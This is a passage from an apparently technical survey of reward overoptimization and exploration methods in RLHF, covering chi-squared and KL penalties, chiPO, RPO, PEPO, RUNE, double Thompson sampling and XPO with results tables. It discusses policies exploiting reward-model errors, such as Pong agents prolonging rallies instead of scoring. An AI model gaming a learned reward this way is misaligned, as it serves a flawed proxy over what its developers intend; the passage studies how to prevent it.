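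Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that output the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. A more powerful search might find worse cases, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the models' errors are light-tailed.

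Light-tailed errors alone are also not enough for a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. If the errors are independent of true rewards and have a finite exponential moment, the weight $e^{(r+e)/\beta}$ splits into a true-reward factor and an error factor, so the errors do not affect the policy's expected true reward. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent and suspect that dependence explains why light-tailed reward models are still overoptimized.

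A variation on one of their examples shows why it matters whether errors depend on true reward. Suppose true rewards among the reference policy's responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Errors are normal with standard deviation 2 for responses with a true reward between -1 and 1, and zero for all others. With $\beta = 0.2$, a KL-regularized policy would reach an average true reward of 5 if there were no errors, or if the errors had the same distribution for every response. Here only mediocre responses can be overrated, so the policy concentrates on the overrated ones and its average true reward is only 0.77.

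Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by bounding the predicted reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that this distorts the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. The KL penalty can also still fail when rewards are bounded, as it does in the 0.001 example, where they lie between 0 and 1.

### A change to the DPO loss

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy, but this doesn't carry over directly, because a chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, from which we can't tell how low the reward was. The paper therefore adds a KL penalty to keep every probability positive, while the chi-squared penalty provides the pessimism.

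Let $z = \pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)$. Under the combined penalty, the reward implied by a policy changes from DPO's $\beta\log z$ to

$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces $\beta\log z$ in the DPO loss with this expression and limits the reward gap between the two responses to a fixed range. For a response that the policy gives less often than the reference policy does, the logarithm dominates and the method behaves like DPO. For a response that it gives much more often, $z$ dominates, and each further doubling of the probability requires about twice the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 10, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty. In the 0.001 example, the combined penalty gives the overrated response a probability of 0.9%.

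Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The last response has a reward of 0 and takes the remaining probability. When $n$ is large, the data contain neither rare response about 14% of the time. The predictor then has no basis for distinguishing them and may favor the wrong one. The table shows how much each method loses in that case, compared with always giving the safe response, when $n$ is 10,000.

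| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

DPO does well only in a narrow range around $\beta = 0.1$, and even there it loses about 25 times as much as χPO does at $\beta = 0.05$. With a large $\beta$, χPO does worse than DPO because it stays too close to the reference policy.

Their theorem covers policies in general, including neural networks. Leaving out constants, χPO falls short of any policy $\pi^*$ by at most

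$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the largest true reward, $V$ limits the reward gaps that a policy can imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the coverage of every candidate. To get this bound, the developer has to choose $\beta$ to suit $C(\pi^*)$, which nobody knows in advance. A choice that ignores it replaces $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ with $C(\pi^*)$, so that a coefficient of 100 multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 10. The factor $e^{2R}$, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley-Terry model, is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on coverage than for predicting its size.

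The theorem also assumes that both responses in every comparison came from the reference policy and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For preferences that a single score cannot represent, Huang and colleagues prove that covering the best policy is not enough for any algorithm.

χPO was tested on TL;DR summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three random seeds.

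| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the standard setting for DPO, the methods do about equally well. χPO is less harmed by long training and a badly chosen $\beta$. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularization, since at the same $\beta$ χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty. The theorem also doesn't cover this test, because the TL;DR comparisons are older than the language model and cannot have come from it.

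### The supervised loss as an adversary

In the four-response example, DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 31%, although it is the best response in the data. In practice, too, DPO often lowers the probability of responses that people preferred. Many developers counteract this by adding a supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding this loss is a form of pessimism.

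They start from a policy that does as well as possible against an unfavourable reward function:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) + c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

As in PET, the last term keeps the reward function consistent with the labelled comparisons. The baseline is a policy that the data cover well, such as the distribution of preferred responses. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum can be reversed without changing the solution. The best policy for a fixed $r$ is then the familiar KL-regularized optimum $\pi_r$, and the objective becomes

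$$\min_r\;\; \beta\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[r] + c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$ cancels the $\log Z_r$ terms. What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[\log\pi_r(a\mid x)] + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_r).$$

The first term is the supervised loss on the baseline's responses, and the second is the ordinary DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO).

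The pessimism comes from the first two terms of the form before the substitution, which grow with the reward of response $a$ at the rate $\pi_r(a) - \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a)$. Minimizing these terms lowers the reward of any response that the policy gives more often than the baseline does, unless the comparisons support a high reward. In the 0.001 example, this rate would be about 0.96 if the baseline gave the overrated response as rarely as the reference policy does.

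Liu and colleagues also give a minimal case with three responses and a single comparison, in which people prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss is smallest when the second has a probability of zero, but it doesn't depend on how the rest is divided between the first and the third, which was never compared. DPO could therefore give the third response half the time. The supervised loss instead puts all the probability on the first.

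Their error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and requires the data to cover only the target policy and the baseline. But swapping the maximum and minimum requires the set of possible reward functions to have a property close to convexity. Linear rewards have this property, but Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not. They prove that without it, the combined loss no longer has a guarantee based on one policy's coverage. The combined loss also fails on their four-response example.

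The measured gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters with RPO, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of DPO-trained models on 150 prompts each. RPO won 56% of the comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, with a standard error of up to four points. It also scored slightly higher than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks. The preferred responses kept a higher probability during training than they did with DPO, but RPO's supervised loss raises that probability directly, so this is weak evidence that overoptimization decreased.

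### When the labelled responses came from other models

Developers often train on responses that their own model did not write. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from many language models, including GPT-4. Responses that are rare under the reference policy may then have many labels, and common ones none, so neither a KL nor a chi-squared penalty tracks the reward predictor's uncertainty. Penalizing distance from the models that wrote the responses would fix this, but it requires their response probabilities, which companies rarely disclose.

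*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble instead. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each with a modified DPO loss, using LoRA adapters to save memory. As in DPO, a higher probability implies a higher reward, so the policy that gives a response the lowest probability also gives it the lowest implied reward. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to this lowest probability, apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

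For example, suppose two policies give three responses these probabilities:

| Response | First policy | Second policy | Minimum | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 75% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |

The second policy gives B the highest probability, but the final policy strongly favours A, which has a high probability under both policies. A language model has too many possible answers to list them all and calculate the last column. PEPO can instead draw an answer from one policy, accept it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability, and try again if it rejects the answer. This takes 1.7 attempts on average in this example and more when the policies disagree, so slow generation is a sign of uncertainty.

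The modified loss adds a second kind of caution by shrinking the estimated reward gap between two responses when there are few comparisons. In the theoretical version, the gap is 0.69 instead of 1.39 for a response that wins 8 of 10 comparisons, but 1.38 instead of 1.39 for one that wins 800 of 1,000. In practice, Barla and colleagues set the size of this adjustment by hand and found that it made little difference.

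PEPO's loss provably depends only on how well the data cover the target policy, even if nobody knows where the data came from. The proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of responses. The proof also requires large ensembles, with 27 policies needed for one prompt with ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, while the experiments worked best with two or three. Extending the guarantee to neural networks with data of unknown origin remains an open problem.

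The experiments used UltraFeedback and measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. DPO improved at first and then got worse with further training, while PEPO levelled off. Each score in the table comes from the method's best point during training.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
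| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Barla and colleagues attribute the gap to where the data came from, which they say means the other two methods' guarantees don't hold. This is clearly true of χPO but less clear for the supervised loss, which needs only examples of preferred responses, and the dataset has those. Neither of the other methods uses an ensemble, so part of PEPO's advantage may come from combining several models, as it did for ensembles of reward predictors. The scores come from a faster version of PEPO that takes the minimum for each token instead of for each complete answer. Even this version has to run every member of the ensemble to generate text.

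## Exploring where the reward predictor is unsure

Most of the methods so far use uncertainty to make a policy more cautious, because they learn from a fixed set of labels. When people keep labelling, developers can also use uncertainty to find which labels would help. They can reward a policy for visiting behaviour on which the predictors disagree, choose which pairs of responses people compare, or send uncertain pairs to a slower but more accurate judge. Visiting uncertain behaviour improves the reward predictor only if someone labels that behaviour, and labelling an uncertain pair helps little if no good policy would choose either response. A judge's verdict can improve the current training signal without improving the predictor.

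### A bonus for uncertain behaviour

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated robot arm a bonus for actions on which its reward predictors disagreed. Their method, RUNE, trains three predictors on comparisons of short clips of the arm's behaviour. At training step $t$, an action $a$ in state $s$ earns

$$\bar r(s,a) + k_t\,u(s,a), \qquad k_t = k_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

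where $\bar r$ is the mean of the three predictions and $u$ is their standard deviation. This is an upper confidence bound whose coefficient shrinks during training. Liang and colleagues set $k_0$ to 0.05 and tried decay rates $\rho$ from 0.00001 to 0.001. At 0.0001, the coefficient halves about every 6,900 steps.

The predictors' outputs always lie between -1 and 1, so even complete disagreement adds a bonus of only about 0.05 to the reward at the start. The bonus should shrink even without the schedule, because the predictors come to agree as labels arrive. The schedule makes the final policy nearly greedy even if the predictors still disagree, but it can end exploration before people have labelled the uncertain behaviour. Whenever new labels arrive, RUNE retrains the predictors and recalculates the reward and bonus of every stored action.

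The experiments used the Meta-World benchmark, with a script in place of a human labeller. The script always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The arm learned with PEBBLE, an existing preference-based algorithm, except on the button task, where it used a method based on PPO. The table shows average success rates over five runs with the full label budget and with half of it.

| Task | Full budget | Full, no bonus | Full, RUNE | Half, no bonus | Half, RUNE |
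|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Door unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Door open | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door close | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window close | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Button press | 20,000 | 46% | 64% | 35% | 51% |

On every task, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as the original algorithm with all of them. Individual comparisons are less certain. On door closing with 500 labels, for example, the success rate without a bonus was 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, consistent with four perfect runs and one complete failure.

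PEBBLE used disagreement to choose which clips to label both with and without RUNE, so RUNE's improvement on the six tasks came from changing what the arm did. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states also made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE learned faster still. On the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, and using five or seven predictors instead of three made little difference.

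*UBP2* (2026) extends the idea to planning. Its planner scores each possible plan by its expected return plus the uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and the long-term value. The method then requests labels for pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than planners without an uncertainty bonus.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

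Using disagreement between reward predictors to choose what people label predates RUNE and has had mixed results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would label, had three predictors estimate which clip in each pair people would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the estimates varied most.

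Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. They called their disagreement rule a crude approximation and thought a better rule would estimate how much each label would improve the policy.

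Collecting all the labels at the start of training caused a more serious problem, because the predictor learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept the same rally going indefinitely. Labelling clips of the policy's current behaviour throughout training can correct such errors, even if the clips are chosen at random.

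Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit from choosing pairs by uncertainty on TL;DR summarization. Their algorithm could request 4,096 human labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one. They tested three rules:

- choose the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%;
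- choose the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities vary most;
- pick an ensemble member at random and choose the comparison to which it gives the highest reward.

None of them produced a significantly more accurate predictor than random choice did. Gleave and Irving note that summarization may be narrow enough for random choice to work well, and that using a fixed pool may hide the benefit of creating more informative pairs.

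### How a poor estimate wastes labels on noise

They suspect that the first rule failed because of label noise. Suppose people have compared one pair of responses 400 times and split evenly, and have compared another pair 10 times and preferred the same response 8 times. A rule that looks for probabilities near 50% picks the first pair and keeps picking it, because more votes won't move the probability far from 50%. But the standard error of that probability is only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the second pair. Ten more votes would reduce the first standard error to 2.47 points and the second to about 8.9.

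Evenly split votes on a pair are informative while the reward gap is unknown, so an even split alone is not a reason to avoid the pair. Once people have established that the gap is close to zero, further votes on the pair are wasted.

If the policy itself receives the bonus, mistaking noise for epistemic uncertainty lowers reward as well as wasting labels. In the earlier three-response example, suppose that labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 for C and 0.1 for B, and that a faulty method uses these values as its uncertainty estimates without dividing them by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels for that response. Once many labels have corrected C's estimate to 0.1, its upper bound with $k=2$ is 1.1, while B's is 1.0. The optimistic rule therefore keeps choosing C and loses 0.7 in reward each time, however many labels it collects. With the correct standard error, 100 labels would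 lower C's upper bound to 0.2.

Disagreement within an ensemble should avoid this mistake, because predictors with enough data will agree that a pair is evenly matched. To test how well disagreement tracks error, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it to label a new training set, so that they knew the exact probability behind every label and could measure each ensemble's error directly. Disagreement was only weakly related to error, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for three predictors and at most 0.36, reached with 42 predictors. At best, disagreement explained 13% of the variation in error.

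They suspect the predictors were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later comparison of pretraining seeds supports this.

Another weakness of the second rule is that it measures disagreement in probabilities instead of rewards. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest at 50%, so the same small disagreement about a reward gap produces nearly six times as much variance in the probability when the gap is 0 as when it is 2. The rule therefore tends to select near-ties, where the labels are noisiest.

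### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had much more success in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $z$ alongside the prompt and response. Changing $z$ changes the predicted reward, and the spread of predictions across values of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. In their version, $z$ selected one of ten small networks, all of which took the internal features of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, as input.

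Training fits every network to the labels but also pulls each one toward its own random starting weights. This keeps the networks' predictions different where the labels provide little information. Gemini Nano's own weights stay fixed, so the extra networks add little computation.

The algorithm chooses a pair to label as follows:

1. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the response that this network scores highest.
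3. It picks a network at random again and takes that network's favourite. If this is the same response, it tries again up to 30 times and then falls back on a random response.
4. The rater chooses between the two responses, and all ten networks learn from the answer.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one reward function at random and chooses the response it scores highest. Double Thompson sampling does this twice because the rater needs two responses.

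Unlike an upper confidence bound, Thompson sampling has no confidence coefficient. It chooses each response with about the probability that the response is the best under the ensemble. In the three-response example, assuming normal errors, it chooses C 55% of the time, B 39% and A 6%, whereas the upper confidence bound chooses C every time. Double Thompson sampling would compare B with C about 82% of the time.

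Dwaracherla and colleagues compared it with three other ways to choose pairs:

- **Passive** sampling takes two responses directly from the language model, which was standard practice.
- **Boltzmann** exploration uses a single reward predictor and favours responses with high scores. It worked best at low temperatures, where it nearly always picks the top responses.
- **Infomax** chooses the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble.

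Infomax can use labels on responses we don't need to know more about. If we add two poor responses to the example, each with an estimate of -1 and a standard error of 0.6, Infomax would compare these two, because their reward gap has the largest standard error of any pair, 0.85. Double Thompson sampling would hardly ever choose either, since each has less than a one in a thousand chance of being the best.

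If two responses both have uncertain rewards relative to a third, comparing them with each other doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan show that some optimistic algorithms waste comparisons on such pairs.

In the experiment, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human rater. The researchers retrained the predictors on recent data after every 32 comparisons. To measure progress, they used the learned predictor to pick the best of 100 responses and calculated how often the simulated rater would prefer it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

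Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also needed fewer than Boltzmann exploration or infomax to reach high performance. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting information that did not help find good responses. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods without uncertainty estimates.

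One prompt illustrates how tracking uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration both predicted the opposite preference at some point. The ensemble's confidence interval still included the correct answer, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected its mistake, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

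Noisy labels alone cannot explain why Gleave and Irving found no benefit, because the simulated rater used by Dwaracherla and colleagues was also noisy. It gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, as it would if it typically chose one response roughly 75% of the time and the other 25%. The studies also differed in their data and measurements. Dwaracherla and colleagues could create new pairs from 100 responses instead of choosing among 16 existing comparisons, and they used up to 40,000 labels instead of 4,096. They measured the quality of the selected response, which depends mainly on ranking the best candidates correctly, whereas Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over all kinds of comparisons.

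The experiment did not train the language model with reinforcement learning. Exploration affected only which pairs the rater saw, and the final selection used the learned reward alone. A developer could explore during labelling and still give users a more cautious policy.

### Online training at a larger scale

The same group later trained the language model as well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model, and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from writing to mathematics. The group updated both the language model and the reward predictor after every 64 comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices.

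The epistemic neural network has 100 ensemble members but adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member's score is the sum of an ordinary reward prediction and the outputs of two small networks, one random and fixed, the other trained on the labels. The trained network can learn to cancel the random one where labels are plentiful, but where they are scarce, the members' scores differ because their random networks differ.

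For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the algorithm labels the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble. For a prompt about whether a comment on water in food was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. Asghari and colleagues do not repeat the comparison. Infomax may waste fewer labels here because the language model improves during training, so fewer of its 16 responses are likely to be poor.

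With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from training online, since online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training. Choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further. Both online methods also needed a small positive constant added to every reinforcement signal, because online training collapsed after a while without it.

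Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels could eventually replace a billion. The projection extrapolates the offline results to 5,000 times the largest amount of data mentioned in the measured comparison. The simulated rater supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the reduction in labels would be as large with human labellers.

Exploration bonuses can also go directly into the language model's training objective, without a separate reward predictor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past comparisons to construct such a bonus for responses that those comparisons cover poorly.

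### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when not to rely on the reward predictor. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast predictor with a language model that reasons before choosing the better response. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors despite differences in style. On its hard part, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. However, calling such a judge for every comparison would make training very slow.

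Their predictor takes both responses together and estimates the reward gap between them. This avoids the problem that separate scores have no common zero point. Its final layer computes a raw gap $g$ and an uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{1 + c\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ contains features of the pair, $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training comparisons covered well, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The estimated gap is $g/u$, so greater uncertainty moves the predicted preference toward 50%. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for averaging a Bradley-Terry probability over uncertainty, with $c$ in place of $\pi/8$.

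The algorithm sends a pair to the judge only if $u$ exceeds a threshold. A familiar pair with $g=0$ stays with the fast predictor, because people may be divided about it and a stronger judge cannot remove that division. An unfamiliar pair may go to the judge even if $g$ is large. If the algorithm instead chose pairs by how close the prediction is to 50%, it would send the familiar pair with $g=0$ to the judge and leave the unfamiliar pair with large $g$ to the fast predictor.

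During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to each prompt. The training signal for a response is its average estimated reward gap from the others, and either the predictor or the judge can estimate each gap. Four responses form six pairs, so sending even some of them to a slow judge soon takes a lot of time.

Xu and colleagues found that the predictor was less accurate on pairs with higher $u$. Sending those pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and it produced better language models. However, the method relies on the judge being right where the predictor is unsure. It also can't correct the predictor's mistakes on pairs with low $u$, since those pairs never reach the judge.

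## Optimistic bonuses built into preference optimization

Most of the exploration methods so far need an ensemble or an extra output layer to measure uncertainty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward predictor to add these to, because its policy already implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each response, up to a constant. Changing the DPO loss therefore changes both the reward estimate and the policy, so one extra term can make both optimistic.

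### Waiting for a good response to turn up

Online DPO is the simplest way to use DPO over repeated labelling rounds. It samples both responses in each comparison from the current policy, so it finds new kinds of response only by chance.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001, and B is better by one point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-regularized policy would choose B 96% of the time. But training starts from the reference policy, and comparing A with itself provides no training signal. If each comparison samples two responses, there is an 82% chance that B never appears in the first 100 comparisons.

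Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can go on for a very long time when $\beta$ is small. For some reference policies, online DPO has a fixed chance of losing at least 1/8 in every one of the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. (Other theorists claim that a KL-regularized policy needs no bonus, under different conditions.)

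### One term added to the loss

Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde a$ from the reference policy. After $t$ rounds, the new policy minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is summed over the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The second term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, so other responses must become more likely. The DPO loss resists giving that probability to responses that have already lost comparisons. It goes to responses that the data have not ruled out.

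This is the supervised loss of regularized preference optimization (RPO) with its sign reversed. If $r$ is the reward function that the policy implies, the substitution used for RPO shows that minimizing the extra term means, on average, maximizing

$$\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r].$$

The first part is the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one that implies the largest improvement over the reference policy, whereas RPO favours the one that implies the smallest improvement over its baseline.

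In the two-response example, let $\alpha = 0.005$, and limit the implied reward gap between B and A to one point in either direction. After a first round that compares A with itself, the DPO loss is the same for every policy, and the extra term is lowest when A is as unlikely as possible. The next policy therefore chooses B 96% of the time. If B loses its first comparison, the DPO loss is 1 higher for ranking B above A than for ranking it below. The extra term offsets only 0.016 of that difference per round, so the policy returns to A. The offset accumulates, though, and after about 64 rounds it exceeds 1 and the policy tries B again. The bonus for a neglected option in UCB1 grows slowly in much the same way.

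If B were one point worse than A, XPO with this fixed $\alpha$ would keep testing B in about 3% of rounds. The theory avoids this by making $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds.

### What XPO guarantees

Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the best policy that XPO produces in $T$ rounds falls short of the KL-regularized optimum by at most

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

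Most symbols mean the same as in the bound for χPO. The new quantity is the coverability $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which measures how well the best sampling distribution would cover all the candidate policies, even if nobody knows that distribution. In the example, the reference policy covers B with a coefficient of 1,000, but an even mixture of A and B covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 2. Guarantees for online DPO depend on the reference policy's coefficient, while XPO's guarantee depends on the coverability.

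The guarantee has practical limitations. Developers need validation data to identify which round produced the best policy, and the recommended $\alpha$ depends on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which they don't know. The extra term also makes the optimization problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

The XPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran for three rounds, with a large batch of comparisons in each. A preference model of about the same size labeled the comparisons, and language models judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

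| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO after three rounds | XPO after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO's lead of about two points on the chat benchmarks is smaller than the variation between training runs, which Xie and colleagues report to be up to three or four points. Training on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, a cruder form of exploration, did comparably well. The resulting model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, though its training used four times as many responses.

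### Bonuses that cancel

Two other groups proposed similar objectives at almost the same time. Shenao Zhang and colleagues' SELM adds essentially the same term as XPO. Cen and colleagues' VPO measures the predicted improvement relative to a "calibration" policy, though in practice it uses the rejected responses in place of that policy. It draws both responses from the current policy.

In 2025 a critique questioned the theory behind these bonuses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, start from a bonus equal to the highest penalized reward that any policy could reach, which under a KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r$. DPO replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the bonus becomes

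$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

Training with the bonus then gives the same policies as training without it, because adding a constant to every reward raises the bonus but changes nothing else. Pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same problem, which arises because the reward has no fixed zero point.

With other penalties the bonus can do harm. Let $u = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and let the penalty be $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(u)]$ for some convex function $f$. If the implied reward is $\beta f'(u)$, with no added constant, the bonus equals

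$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big].$$

For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the policy's own, the bonus is the average of $\log u$ up to constants. For the Hellinger distance, it is the average of $\sqrt u$. Both functions are concave and the average of $u$ is always 1, so both bonuses are highest when $u = 1$ everywhere, which means the policy equals the reference. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses 90% and 10% of the time, moving to an even split lowers the average of $\sqrt u$ from 1 to 0.89, so the bonus discourages sampling the rarer response more often.

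Li and colleagues' extension of this conclusion to the chi-squared penalty appears to be wrong. Their proof finds a stationary point of the bonus but doesn't check that it is a maximum. With this penalty, the bonus is, up to constants, the average of $u^2$. This average is the coverage coefficient, which is *lowest* at the reference policy, so maximizing the bonus pushes the policy away from the reference.

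The criticism also doesn't invalidate XPO's own loss. Only $\beta\log Z_r$ by itself cancels, and XPO subtracts the reference policy's average reward from it, which removes the arbitrary constant. Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice are effective, but they argue that earlier justifications either don't hold or depend on steps that work only for the usual KL penalty.

### The general exploratory bonus

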